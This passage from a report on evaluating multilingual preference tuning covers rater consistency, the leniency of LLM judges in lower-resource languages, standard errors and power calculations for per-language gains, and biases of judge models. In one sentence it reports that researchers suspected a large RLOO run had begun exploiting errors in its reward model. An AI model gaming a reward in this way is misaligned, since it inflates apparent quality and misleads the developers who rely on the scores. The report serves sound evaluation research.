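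Their prompts began as English templates with blanks for details such as a country or a holiday. Native speakers translated the templates and filled in the blanks for their own region. One template asks how to politely request a second helping of food at a friend's family gathering. Models such as GPT-4o wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three people graded both from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local ways of speaking, or accuracy about local matters, depending on the prompt. On local accuracy, an answer with no obvious errors but little depth earns a 3, while one that offends locals by overexplaining their own basic customs earns a 1.

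Whitehouse and colleagues also used a judge trained on these grades to tune Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Speakers of ten better-resourced varieties then graded the model's answers from before and after tuning. The tuned model won 55.7 percent of the comparisons and lost 35.2 percent, a gain of 20.5 points, and the mean grade rose from 3.31 to 3.67. The starting model was therefore a little better than a pass, and the tuned model still fell short of "good". Both grades are averages over the ten varieties, so the answers in any one of them could be much worse.

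Comparing grades between languages assumes that a 3 means the same to a Thai rater as to a German one. The MENLO raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But this measures agreement among people grading the same answers in the same language. Thai raters could all agree and still be stricter than German raters. The team tried to prevent this with shared rubrics and a practice test in English, and raters who scored below 80 percent had to retrain. That probably helped, though a test in English can't measure how strictly someone grades in Thai.

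The assumption fails when the raters are language models. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four model judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale of 1 to 5, average grades differed between languages by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French and Italian near the bottom. Zhou and colleagues compare this to restaurant reviews, where 3.5 stars on a Japanese site can mean outstanding food, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. The difference between languages is larger than the 0.36-point improvement that human raters saw in the tuned Qwen model. If a judge gives a model's Hindi and French answers the same grade, the Hindi ones may well be worse.

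Models are also worse at grading a single answer than at choosing between two. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, tested three judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1, on the MENLO data. When shown two answers with different human grades, the judges picked the higher-graded one 72 to 75 percent of the time. When they graded answers one at a time, their grades had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human grades.

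Whitehouse and colleagues found that showing the judge both answers and asking for a separate grade for each partly solves the problem. GPT-4.1's grades then matched the human verdict of win, loss or tie on 59 percent of pairs, up from 42 percent when it graded the answers separately. A developer can estimate both gain and quality by showing a judge the starting model's answer and the tuned model's answer in this way. But the quality estimate can be badly off. For the tuned Qwen model in the ten varieties, the judge closest to the human raters gave a mean grade of 4.22, while people gave 3.67.

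### Comparison with the model's own English answer

A model's Korean answer can also be compared with its answer to the same prompt in English. A bilingual rater grades both answers or says which is better. If the English answer is usually rated higher, Korean speakers are getting less from the model than English speakers, however far it leads Llama-3 in Korean.

This method assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing and that a good answer has the same content in both languages. The assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but poor for a letter to a landlord, since tenancy law and forms of politeness differ between countries. The method also uses the English answer as the standard, so a poor Korean answer can look fine next to an equally poor English one.

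The gap between two languages is hard to interpret without the grades for each. Suppose raters grade the English answers at 4.4 and the Korean ones at 3.9 before tuning. If the grades rise to 4.6 and 4.0, both groups of users are better off, but the gap has grown from 0.5 to 0.6. If English instead falls to 4.0 and Korean stays at 3.9, the gap shrinks to 0.1 without any benefit to Korean speakers.

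The rater must also be equally strict in both languages, and some reward models are not. One of the prompts that Zhou and colleagues used was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. One reward model gave a bad answer, which accepted the premise, a score of −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian translation. A developer who relied on those scores would conclude that the answer was much better in Ukrainian, although its content was the same.

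## How unequal the gains were in a 23-language experiment, and how much was chance

In the 23-language experiment, preference tuning improved the model on average, but some languages gained far more than others. The experiment dates from 2024 and used Aya 23 8B, a small model even then, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to the assistants of 2026. It is still the most useful case to work through, because Dang and colleagues published the wins, ties and losses for every language, which lets anyone estimate how much of the inequality could be luck.

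### Gains by language

The two largest training runs each used 10,000 prompts in every language, one with DPO and the other with RLOO. DPO's gains averaged 11.2 points and ranged from +26.5 in English to −10.5 in Spanish, the only loss in either run. RLOO's gains averaged 16.4 points and ranged from +36.0 in Hindi to +7.0 in French.

The table lists the gains, in percentage points, for six languages that Chen and Jumelet classified by amount of web text, to check whether the languages with the most data gained the most.

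| Language | Tokens in Common Crawl | DPO gain | RLOO gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | more than 100 billion | +26.5 | +18.0 |
| Russian | more than 100 billion | +1.0 | +9.0 |
| Spanish | more than 100 billion | −10.5 | +19.0 |
| Portuguese | 1 billion to 100 billion | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Dutch | 1 billion to 100 billion | +12.5 | +8.0 |
| Turkish | 1 billion to 100 billion | +8.0 | +19.0 |

Under DPO, the best and worst results were both in the top tier. Hindi, which has much less web text than Spanish or Russian, ranked first under RLOO and second under DPO, with a DPO gain of 25.5 points. Romanian (+24.5) and Japanese (+21.5) followed under DPO, while Czech, Greek and Chinese gained 3 points or less.

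A different grouping leads to the same conclusion. Kreutzer and colleagues sort European languages into resource levels by number of speakers, and the experiment included eleven of those languages. The seven in the top group gained an average of 8.9 points under DPO and 15.0 under RLOO. The four in the middle group (Czech, Dutch, Greek and Romanian) gained an average of 10.3 under DPO and 14.5 under RLOO. None of the eleven is in the lowest group, and Aya 23 covers no language with as little available text as Yoruba or Wolof, so the experiment cannot show how the lowest-resource languages would fare.

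### The margin of error in one language

A standard error measures how far a result would typically move if someone repeated the test with 200 other prompts of the same kind. Dang and colleagues give no standard errors, so those below, and the tests based on them, were calculated for this report from the paper's published tables.

Score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses, the average score is w − l, which is the margin. The average of the squared scores is w + l, because wins and losses both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so with n prompts the standard error of the margin is

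SE = √( (w + l − (w − l)²) / n )

For Spanish under DPO, w is 0.395 and l is 0.500. The variance is 0.895 − 0.011 = 0.884, and dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.066, or 6.6 points. The standard errors for the other languages are between 6.1 and 6.8 points in both runs.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result. For Spanish, it runs from −23.5 to +2.5 points. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a large loss to a small gain, so this result alone does not establish that DPO made the model worse in Spanish.

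Even if DPO had truly gained 11.2 points in every language, a standard error of 6.6 would give each language about a 4.5 percent chance of showing a loss, and the chance of at least one loss among the 23 languages would be about 65 percent. A result as bad as the −10.5 for Spanish would appear in at least one language only about 1 percent of the time. The evidence that Spanish gained less than the average is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lost anything.

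Many of the gains are uncertain too. The interval lies entirely above zero in only eight of the 23 languages under DPO and in 13 under RLOO. The French gain under RLOO is +7.0, but its interval includes zero.

### Testing whether the gains differ

Some differences between 23 measured gains are bound to appear even if all the true gains are equal. A standard test compares the spread of the results with the spread that chance would produce:

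Q = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² / SE²

Here gᵢ is the gain in language i and ḡ is the average gain. If the true gains were all equal, Q would be about 22 on average, one less than the number of languages. A larger Q is evidence that the true gains differ.

With a common standard error of 6.6 points, Q is about 40 for DPO. If the gains were equal in every language, chance would produce a value at least that large about 1 percent of the time, so the DPO gains probably differ between languages. For RLOO, Q is about 28, and the corresponding probability is about 19 percent. Giving each language its own standard error changes these probabilities only slightly, to 0.9 and 15 percent. The RLOO results are therefore compatible with equal gains across languages, though they don't show that the gains were equal.

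The evidence that DPO's gains were unequal depends heavily on Spanish. Without it, Q falls to about 29 for the remaining 22 languages, and the probability of a Q at least that large arising by chance rises to 12 percent. Removing the most extreme result always lowers Q, so this doesn't prove that the other languages gained equally. But there is little evidence that DPO helped, say, Romanian more than Czech.

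Testing only the largest gap would be misleading, because it was picked from 253 possible pairs of languages. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 13 of those pairs would look significant even if all the true gains were equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.02 percent. Under DPO, the 37-point gap between English and Spanish is still significant, since chance would produce a gap that large in a given pair only about 0.006 percent of the time. Spanish also differs significantly from Hindi and, narrowly, from Romanian. No other DPO pair differs significantly, and no RLOO pair does, including Hindi and French, which are 29 points apart.

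Even a gap that passes is probably too large as measured. English came out on top partly because it did well and partly because it was lucky, and Spanish came last for the opposite reasons. The size of this effect can be estimated by subtracting the variance due to chance from the variance of the results. The DPO gains have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, of which chance accounts for 6.6, so

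true spread ≈ √(8.9² − 6.6²) ≈ 6.0 points

For RLOO the same subtraction gives about 3.4 points. Chance therefore accounts for more than half of the variance in the DPO gains and nearly four fifths of the variance in the RLOO gains. The best guess for each language moves its measured gain toward the average by the same proportion. Under DPO, that puts Spanish at about +1 and English at about +18, a gap of 17 points instead of 37. Under RLOO, Hindi drops from 36 to about 20 and French rises from 7 to about 14. These estimates are rough because 23 languages are not many for measuring a spread, but they predict a repeat experiment better than the raw gains do.

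### Agreement between DPO and RLOO

If some languages are harder to improve, they should gain little under both DPO and RLOO. Gains under the two methods correlate at about 0.4, with a 95 percent interval from just below zero to about 0.7. Hindi and Japanese did well in both runs, and Russian and Greek did poorly in both. Spanish, Czech and Indonesian ranked differently in the two runs. Czech, for example, gained 1.5 points under DPO and 23.0 under RLOO.

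If the true gains under the two methods were perfectly correlated and the errors were independent, noise this large would still reduce the expected correlation between the measured gains to about 0.3, so a correlation of 0.4 does not imply weak agreement. The errors are probably not independent, though, because both runs used the same test prompts and the same starting model. If the starting model happens to be bad at several of the 200 Hindi prompts, both tuned models will tend to win on them. That would produce some agreement even if no language were easier to improve than another.

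The Spanish results differ by 29.5 points between the methods, which chance doesn't easily explain, even allowing for 23 such comparisons. Spanish therefore probably did poorly under DPO because of something specific to that run, not because tuning in Spanish is generally difficult.

### Shared prompts

The calculations so far treat the 200 prompts in each language as a separate sample, but they are translations of the same 200 English prompts. If tuning helps with recipes and hurts with riddles, it may do so in both Korean and Polish, which would make the two languages' results correlated.

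When chance pushes the results for different languages in the same direction, the differences between languages become more certain, but the average gain becomes less certain because averaging over 23 languages removes less of the error. The standard error of the average would be 1.4 points if the results were independent, and about 3.2 points if the verdicts on the same prompt in two languages had a correlation of 0.2. Even then, an average gain of 16.4 points is much too large to attribute to chance.

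Luck shared by two languages cancels out when their gains are compared, so the true standard error of the difference is smaller than the calculation assumes. With the same correlation of 0.2, Q for RLOO would rise from 28 to about 35, and the probability of a Q at least that large if the gains were equal would drop from 19 to about 4 percent. The RLOO gains might then count as unequal. The correlation can be measured from the individual verdicts, but the published tables give only totals for each language.

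The translations could also create differences. Under DPO, the 17 languages with unedited NLLB prompts gained an average of 11.8 points, while the five with corrected prompts gained 6.4. That would fit a tuned model that had learned to handle NLLB's phrasing. Under RLOO, however, the averages were nearly equal, at 16.3 and 16.5. The five languages with corrected prompts include both Hindi and Spanish, and a comparison of two such small and varied groups can't show whether the translations affected the gains.

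### Sampled answers

The standard error already includes the luck of sampling one answer per prompt, because a lucky or unlucky answer adds to the scatter among the 200 verdicts. It does not include the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Dang and colleagues used 0.75 throughout.

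A different temperature can change the results a great deal, and by different amounts in different languages. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B at three temperatures, using 500 prompts per language. These were Aya's margins over its rival, in percentage points:

| Language | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +49.4 | +54.6 | +79.0 |
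| Persian | +18.4 | +42.8 | +81.2 |
| Japanese | −10.0 | −3.3 | +42.6 |
| Portuguese | −12.0 | −15.2 | +19.0 |

At temperature 0, Aya's lead over Qwen is 31 points smaller in Persian than in Hindi, but at temperature 1.0 the two leads are almost equal. In Japanese and Portuguese, the winner changes between the two temperatures. Kreutzer and colleagues used 1.0 for their main comparison and noticed afterwards that it hurt Qwen's answers, especially in languages where those answers were already worse. Aya's average lead of 49 points in that comparison is therefore inflated.

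These figures are leads over a rival model. Gains over a model's own starting point may be less sensitive to temperature, because a tuned model should resemble its starting model more closely than Aya resembles Qwen. But if the starting model makes more mistakes at high temperatures in Hindi than in French, and tuning reduces those mistakes, then part of Hindi's large gain would disappear if both models ran at temperature 0.

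### Single training runs

The confidence interval for Spanish, −23.5 to +2.5, applies to one particular tuned model. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and a second run with the same method and data would produce a somewhat different model. Both results in the tables come from single runs, so we can't tell from them how much the Spanish gain would vary between runs. The interval is therefore too narrow for a claim about DPO in general.

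Other kinds of training give an idea of how much results can vary between runs. In *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026) trained models to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, then tested them on tasks such as labeling parts of speech. They repeated their main experiments with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. With the same method, the standard deviation of average part-of-speech accuracy between seeds was 0.4 points for XLM-R, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it, and 6.0 points for Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma figure is nearly as large as the standard error in one language of the Aya experiment, even though it applies to an average over many languages. Preference tuning may vary more or less than this, and repeated runs would be needed to find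 out.

Computing time makes repeated runs difficult. Dang and colleagues report that many of their runs took about five days on a machine with eight H100 processors, so running each method three times would have added weeks of computing.

The researchers also chose which version of each model to report. For most runs the best version was the last one, after two passes through the data, but the large RLOO run got much worse after half a pass, so they used the version from that point. They suspect that the model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. If they compared versions on the same 200 prompts, the reported average is probably a little too high, because choosing the best of several noisy results tends to favor lucky ones. The choice may also have affected the differences between languages, since another stopping point could have suited French better and Hindi worse.

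### How many prompts a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent. For a difference of size δ between the gains in two languages, at the 5 percent threshold, the number of prompts needed in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2v / δ²

where v is the variance of a single prompt's score, about 0.87 in the Aya experiment. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For a difference of 10 points, δ is 0.10 and n is about 1,370, or roughly 1,400 prompts in each language. The table applies the same formula to the sizes of some common test sets.

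| Prompts per language | Standard error of one gain | Gap between two languages detectable with 80% power | Power to detect a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (translated Dolly) | 6.6 points | 26 points | 19% |
| 500 (m-ArenaHard) | 4.2 points | 17 points | 39% |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 3.3 points | 13 points | 57% |
| 1,400 | 2.5 points | 10 points | 81% |

With 200 prompts, a researcher would miss a true 10-point gap about four times out of five. A gap that size matters to users because it could mean that tuning improves one more answer in every ten in one language than in the other. That miss rate applies to a single pair of languages chosen in advance. Finding a 10-point gap anywhere among the 253 pairs, with the Bonferroni correction, would take about 3,600 prompts per language.

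Using the same prompts in every language reduces the number needed. If verdicts on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2 between languages, about 1,100 prompts would be enough instead of 1,400. Generating several answers to each prompt also helps, but it only reduces the noise from random variation in the model's answers. Even 1,000 answers to each of the 200 Dolly prompts would not show how the model handles other requests.

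Using 1,400 prompts in each of 23 languages would mean about 32,000 comparisons for each version of the model, seven times as many as in the experiment. A judge model can handle that many, but checking the translations is harder because it requires people who know each language.

Another option is to compare groups of languages, which takes less data. If a researcher decides in advance to compare the 11 better-resourced languages of the 23 with the other 12, averaging within each group removes much of the noise, and 200 prompts per language are enough to detect a difference of about 8 points between the groups. The existing test sets can therefore reveal a moderate disadvantage shared by a whole group, although they are too small to rank individual languages.

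### Reporting practice since 2024

Machine translation researchers faced similar problems earlier, and Kreutzer and colleagues draw on that field to recommend how to test multilingual models. They report that in machine translation about 1,500 sentences usually give enough statistical power to rank even closely matched systems, far more than most multilingual chat tests contain. In their comparison of Aya and Qwen, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to establish a difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. The number of prompts needed depends on how far apart the models are in each language, so a test set that is large enough for one language can be far too small for another.

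They ask developers to test differences for statistical significance, correct for the number of tests, and estimate power. If answers are sampled, developers should also report how much the results vary between samples. They also warn that with enough prompts, a difference too small for any user to notice becomes statistically significant.

They advise publishing the result for every language alongside the averages and taking into account which languages each model supports. Their example is a European leaderboard of models that were not tuned for chat, where Mixtral 8x7B ranked second overall but only fourth in languages with fewer than 10 million speakers. A developer who relied on the average to choose a model for Danish or Latvian would have ranked Mixtral too high.

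Kreutzer and colleagues also prefer prompts that people wrote in the language being tested, and want developers who use translations to measure their quality. They recommend reading and categorizing the answers, since a win rate doesn't show what went wrong. They also want developers to publish the exact prompts, the models' answers and the verdict on each prompt. With this material from the Aya experiment, others could have measured how strongly results in different languages are correlated, and Spanish speakers could have read the answers that lost.

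Dang and colleagues met some of the points on this list in the 2024 experiment by publishing every language's wins, ties and losses, the judge's instructions and the temperature. All the calculations above depend on those counts. But the paper reported no standard errors or significance tests. Julia Kreutzer was an author of both papers, so the later advice partly corrects her own group's practice.

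She also co-wrote the 2026 report on Tiny Aya, which follows some of the advice. Salamanca and colleagues measured the quality of their translated prompts and published scores for each language along with the judge's instructions. They generated all answers at temperature 0, which removes sampling noise and makes the test repeatable, though users who run the model at a higher temperature will get different answers. On the translated Dolly prompts, the report lists Tiny Aya's score as 86.9 (6.2) and Gemma 3 4B's as 77.6 (24.9). The bracketed numbers are standard deviations across languages. They show that Gemma's quality varies far more from language to language, but a reader could easily mistake them for margins of error. The tables don't show how much any language's score would change with other prompts.

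Some recent work does include significance tests. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results without assuming they follow a bell curve, to check whether machine-translated and corrected versions of a benchmark gave different scores. Translation quality made no substantial difference to how the models compared with one another.

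Nguyen and colleagues come closest to what a study of unequal gains requires, because they use three seeds, report results by resource level, and count how often a method helps. Their method chooses training languages by how much difficulty the model has with them, and they compared it with choosing languages at random. With XLM-R, it raised the average by 0.67 points and did better in 64.2 percent of 441 cases, each a combination of language, task and seed. With Gemma 2 9B, the average rose by nearly as much, 0.60 points, but the method did better in only 51.0 percent of cases, so it was about as likely to do worse as better in any given case. The averages alone therefore don't show that the improvement was more widespread with XLM-R.

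## Whether the judge is equally reliable in every language

A judge model may make more mistakes in Swahili than in English. Win rates are often defended on the grounds that both answers to a prompt face the same judge. This keeps the comparison fair when the judge is equally harsh on both answers in a language such as Greek, but it doesn't correct for random mistakes, which shrink the measured gain most where the judge is weakest. It also doesn't correct for a judge's preference for something that only one of the models does, such as writing longer answers.

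### How random mistakes shrink a gain

Suppose the judge picks the truly better answer with probability a, errs equally often in both directions and never declares a tie. If W and L are the true percentages of wins and losses, the judge reports aW + (1 − a)L wins and aL + (1 − a)W losses. The reported margin is the difference between the two:

reported margin = (2a − 1)(W − L)

Suppose the tuned model truly wins 65 of every 100 contests in each of two languages, a margin of 30 points. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time in the first language, the measured result is 62 wins and 38 losses, a margin of 24 points. If it is right only 65 percent of the time in the second, the measured margin is 9 points, so the first gain looks almost three times as large. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the margin is about 7 points, so a developer would see a clear improvement in the first language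 and no reliable evidence of one in the second.

An accuracy of 65 percent is realistic for a small judge. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them, for instance by deleting sentences or changing numbers. A compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B then compared each original with its damaged version. Excluding ties, it chose the original 83.5 percent of the time in Hindi and 66 percent of the time in Swahili. At those rates, a true margin of 30 would appear as about 20 in Hindi and 10 in Swahili.

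The reliability of stronger judges also varies by language. For each of the 47 language varieties in the MENLO data, Liu and colleagues report how often GPT-6.1 preferred the answer that native speakers had graded higher. They count a tie as half right, and the formula still holds if *a* is calculated the same way. The last column shows the formula's result for a true margin of 30 points.

| Language variety | GPT-6.1's agreement with speakers | Reported margin if the true margin is 30 |
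|---|---|---|
| Korean | 82.4% | 19 |
| Turkish | 78.5% | 17 |
| Swahili | 75.2% | 15 |
| English (United States) | 69.6% | 12 |
| Hindi | 61.8% | 7 |
| Swedish | 55.7% | 3 |

These figures don't follow resource level, since the judge agreed with speakers more often in Swahili than in American English. They are also rough, each with a standard error of around 4 points, because there are on average about 110 pairs per variety. The 47 figures have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, somewhat more than chance alone would produce, so some of the differences are probably real.

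A judge could agree with human graders less often in Swedish than in Korean and still be equally reliable in both. The two answers being compared may be closer in quality in Swedish, or the Swedish graders may be less careful. Answers of similar quality are hard to judge, and they are common in evaluations of preference tuning because a tuned model often answers much as its starting model did.

The formula also puts a lower limit on the judge's accuracy. In the 23-language experiment, RLOO's measured gain in Hindi was 36 points. Even if the tuned model had truly won every contest, a judge with random errors would have needed an accuracy of at least 68 percent to produce that margin. The French gain of 7 points sets almost no limit, because it could come from a true margin of 9 points with a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, or a true margin of 35 points with one that is right 60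 percent of the time.

### Preferences that favor one model

Some errors consistently help the same model. Suppose the judge decides a share b of the contests by a feature that only the tuned model's answers have, such as greater length, and judges the rest as before. The margin becomes

reported margin = 100b + (1 − b)(2a − 1)(W − L)

If b is 0.1, a model that tuning has not improved shows a gain of 10 points. If b is 0.1 in Hindi and 0.02 in English, a model that has not improved in either language shows a gain 8 points larger in Hindi than in English.

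If the judge favors whichever answer comes first, randomizing the order removes the term 100b but leaves the factor (1 − b), so the margin still shrinks as it does with random mistakes.

The judge's bias toward longer answers may well differ between languages. KC lengthened good answers by repeating some of their sentences, which made them worse. The small Qwen judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 verdicts in English, 7 of 40 in both Arabic and Swahili, and 10 of 40 in Hindi. Each set of 40 verdicts comes from only ten original answers, which is too few to measure the size of the problem but enough to justify a larger test.

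In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had speakers of ten Indian languages and a GPT-4 judge compare the same pairs of chatbot answers. Both slightly preferred longer answers, and the speakers did so a little more than GPT-4. Some of the judge's preference for length may therefore reflect what readers want.

The human annotators and GPT-4 disagreed more about fluent answers that contained invented facts. When the annotators found fabrications in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87 percent of comparisons, while the annotators did so in 53 percent. Watts and colleagues also noticed that confidently presented fabrications misled GPT-4 more easily. Preference tuning can make answers more fluent without making them more accurate, and a judge that misses factual errors in Bengali would count that as a gain.

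Newer judges can still miss more errors in low-resource languages than in English. Liu and colleagues tested Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI that outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of writing text, by asking it whether proposed answers to exam questions were correct. In seven low-resource languages, 8.25 percent of all the answers Jev checked were wrong answers that it accepted but had rejected in English, compared with about 1 percent for GPT-6.1. Jev's accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, was 93.6 percent in English and 74.9 percent in Yoruba.

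### Leniency toward low-resource languages

Judges give identical content higher grades in some languages than in others, as the Hindi and French grades showed. Zhou and colleagues found that grades are higher in lower-resource languages, meaning those with less web text. For reward models, the rank correlation between resource level and score was −0.81. The pattern was also clear in GPT-4.1-mini, whose average grades for the same safety-related answers differed by up to 0.63 points between languages on a five-point scale.

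Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model applies a looser standard when it is uncertain, which could raise scores in languages it handles poorly. Scores did rise with several measures of uncertainty, including how improbable the model found the text. But uncertainty doesn't fully explain the scores, because language still predicted them after the researchers controlled for improbability.

Comparing two answers in the same language mostly cancels a judge's bias for or against that language, because an extra half point for every Hindi answer doesn't change which of two Hindi answers wins. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators often ranked pairs correctly more than 90 percent of the time in languages whose scores were far apart. One reward model ranked 93 percent of English safety pairs correctly and 87 percent of Ukrainian ones. But with the same passing score for both languages, it accepted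 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

Leniency is therefore a much bigger problem for grades and passing scores than for win rates, though it doesn't cancel completely. After Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's average, 18.8 percent of the remaining variation in scores came from particular items scoring unusually high or low in particular languages. If the judge gives one of two Hindi answers an extra point, the winner can change.

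### Consistency across languages and what κ measures

A judge should give the same verdict on the same content in any language. Researchers test this by showing it parallel translations and treating its verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater. They usually report the agreement as κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

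Cohen's κ measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, and Fleiss' κ does the same for more than two. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose a judge accepts half the answers in each of two languages and gives the same verdict in both languages on 93 percent of them. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so κ is 0.43 / 0.50, or 0.86. If the judge instead accepts 95 percent of the answers in each language, chance agreement rises to 90.5 percent, and the same 93 percent observed agreement gives a κ of 0.26.

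*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse on parallel data in 25 languages, covering question answering, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. The judges either marked an answer as correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. Average κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.3. Verdicts in languages such as Spanish and German agreed with the English verdicts more than those in low-resource languages did. On mathematics, one judge's verdicts in Telugu matched its English verdicts no more often than chance.

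However, Fu and Liu used only reference answers, which were all supposed to be correct, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 percent of the question-answering items and had a κ of just 0.14. Together, these figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o had the highest κ in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted only 66 percent of them. This implies about 79 percent agreement between two languages, so GPT-4o changed its verdict more often than GPT-3.5 despite its higher κ.

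Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, ran into the same problem when they scored reference answers in 27 languages. Because raw agreement was substantial, they think κ collapsed in their data because the scores were lopsided. The figure of 0.3 shows that judges tend to reject different correct answers in different languages, but not that most verdicts change with the language. It is also little evidence about comparisons between two answers, which Fu and Liu did not test.

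Liu and colleagues balanced their data by pairing each exam question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Across 23 languages, Fleiss' κ was 0.95 for GPT-6.1, 0.81 for Jev and 0.63 for Qwen3.8 27B. So the best judges of 2026 are very consistent on questions with a definite answer.

### Agreement with speakers

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong in every language. GPT-6.1 was by far the most consistent of the three judges on the exam questions, but it agreed with speakers slightly less often than the other two on the MENLO pairs. Exam questions have one right answer, while many MENLO prompts test tone or fit with local customs, where the standard has to come from people who use the language in daily life.

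Pariksha, a study of Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, was an early large comparison of human and model judges. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts in each of ten languages, half of them about local culture, and 30 models each answered some or all of the sets. Three speakers and GPT-4 judged each of 21,690 pairs of responses. On average, GPT-4 agreed with the speakers almost as well as they agreed with each other (Fleiss' κ of 0.49 versus 0.54).

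Agreement between the speakers and GPT-4 was below average on cultural prompts, such as why Telugu parents pay for the birth of a daughter's first child. κ was 0.44 on these prompts, compared with 0.55 on health and finance. Agreement was particularly low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. It was also lower when GPT-4 graded one answer at a time, with a κ of 0.31.

Even so, speakers and GPT-4 ranked the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. The formula predicts this, because random mistakes shrink the differences between models in one language but keep the models in the same order. A judge can therefore rank models well within Bengali and still compare the gains in Bengali and Gujarati poorly.

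A 2024 test comes closer to comparing a tuned model with its starting model. People and GPT-4 both compared the first Aya model with a version trained further to refuse harmful requests, using translated Dolly prompts that professionals had corrected. On average, people preferred the original in 36 percent of comparisons and the safer version in 28 percent, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 preferred the original in 50 percent and the safer version in 38 percent. Both favored the original by similar margins, 8 and 12 points, although GPT-4 declared only a third as many ties. In Hindi, people called 59 percent of the comparisons ties.

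In a more recent safety test, a judge model's labels differed from human labels by more than 5 percent in six of ten languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The labels also differed in English, most of all on privacy, where some answers began with a warning and then gave out the information anyway.

Researchers often don't check the judge's reliability in the languages where a check would be most useful. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language. One of them built a judge for dialogues in five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no check, including three that judged answers in low-resource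 languages. Of the 33 papers, 15 relied on a single family of judge models, and none covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

### Answers in the wrong language

A chatbot sometimes replies to a Korean prompt in English, or starts in Korean and switches halfway. Marchisio and colleagues call this language confusion and measure it with a line-level pass rate, the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. Their benchmark also has a line-level accuracy, which gives partial credit to an answer that switches only briefly, as *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* explains.

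How much answers in the wrong language affect the measured gain depends on the judge's instructions. Suppose the starting model answers 10 of 100 Korean prompts in English, the tuned model answers all of them in Korean, and the two are otherwise equally good. The measured gain is 10 points if the judge always enforces a rule that answers must be in the prompt's language, and zero if it considers only content.

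Dang and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo which language the answers should be in. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) instead tells the judge not to penalize an answer in another language if the central fact is correct, and notes that compliance with the requested language then needs its own label. Win rates based on such different rules aren't comparable, even with the same judge and prompts.

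Judges also do not always follow instructions about language. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), between 10 and 14 percent of verdicts flipped when the language of the answers changed, although the prompt told the judge not to favor a language unless it was directly relevant. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that when judges had to choose between an English answer and one in another language, their accuracy depended strongly on the region the other language came from. If a starting model often answers in English when prompted in another language, many of its comparisons with the tuned model will also pair English with another language, and the judge may be less reliable on these than on comparisons within one language.

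The result is easier to interpret if a separate program identifies the language of each answer, as in Salamanca and colleagues' work on Tiny Aya. A developer can then report how often tuning corrected the language, and recalculate the gain on the prompts where both models answered in the right language.

### Better prompts, more judges and checks by speakers

Showing the judge each pair in both orders exposes verdicts that depend on position. GPT-6.1 chose the same answer both times for 94.6 percent of the MENLO pairs and Qwen3.8 27B for 76.6 percent. The small Qwen judge in KC's test gave the same verdict in both orders for 67 percent of the Hindi pairs and 48 percent of the Swahili ones. Counting contradictory verdicts as ties makes the result less noisy, but it can't restore the lost part of the margin, because the judge gave no usable verdict on those pairs. It also doesn't correct a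 preference for long answers.

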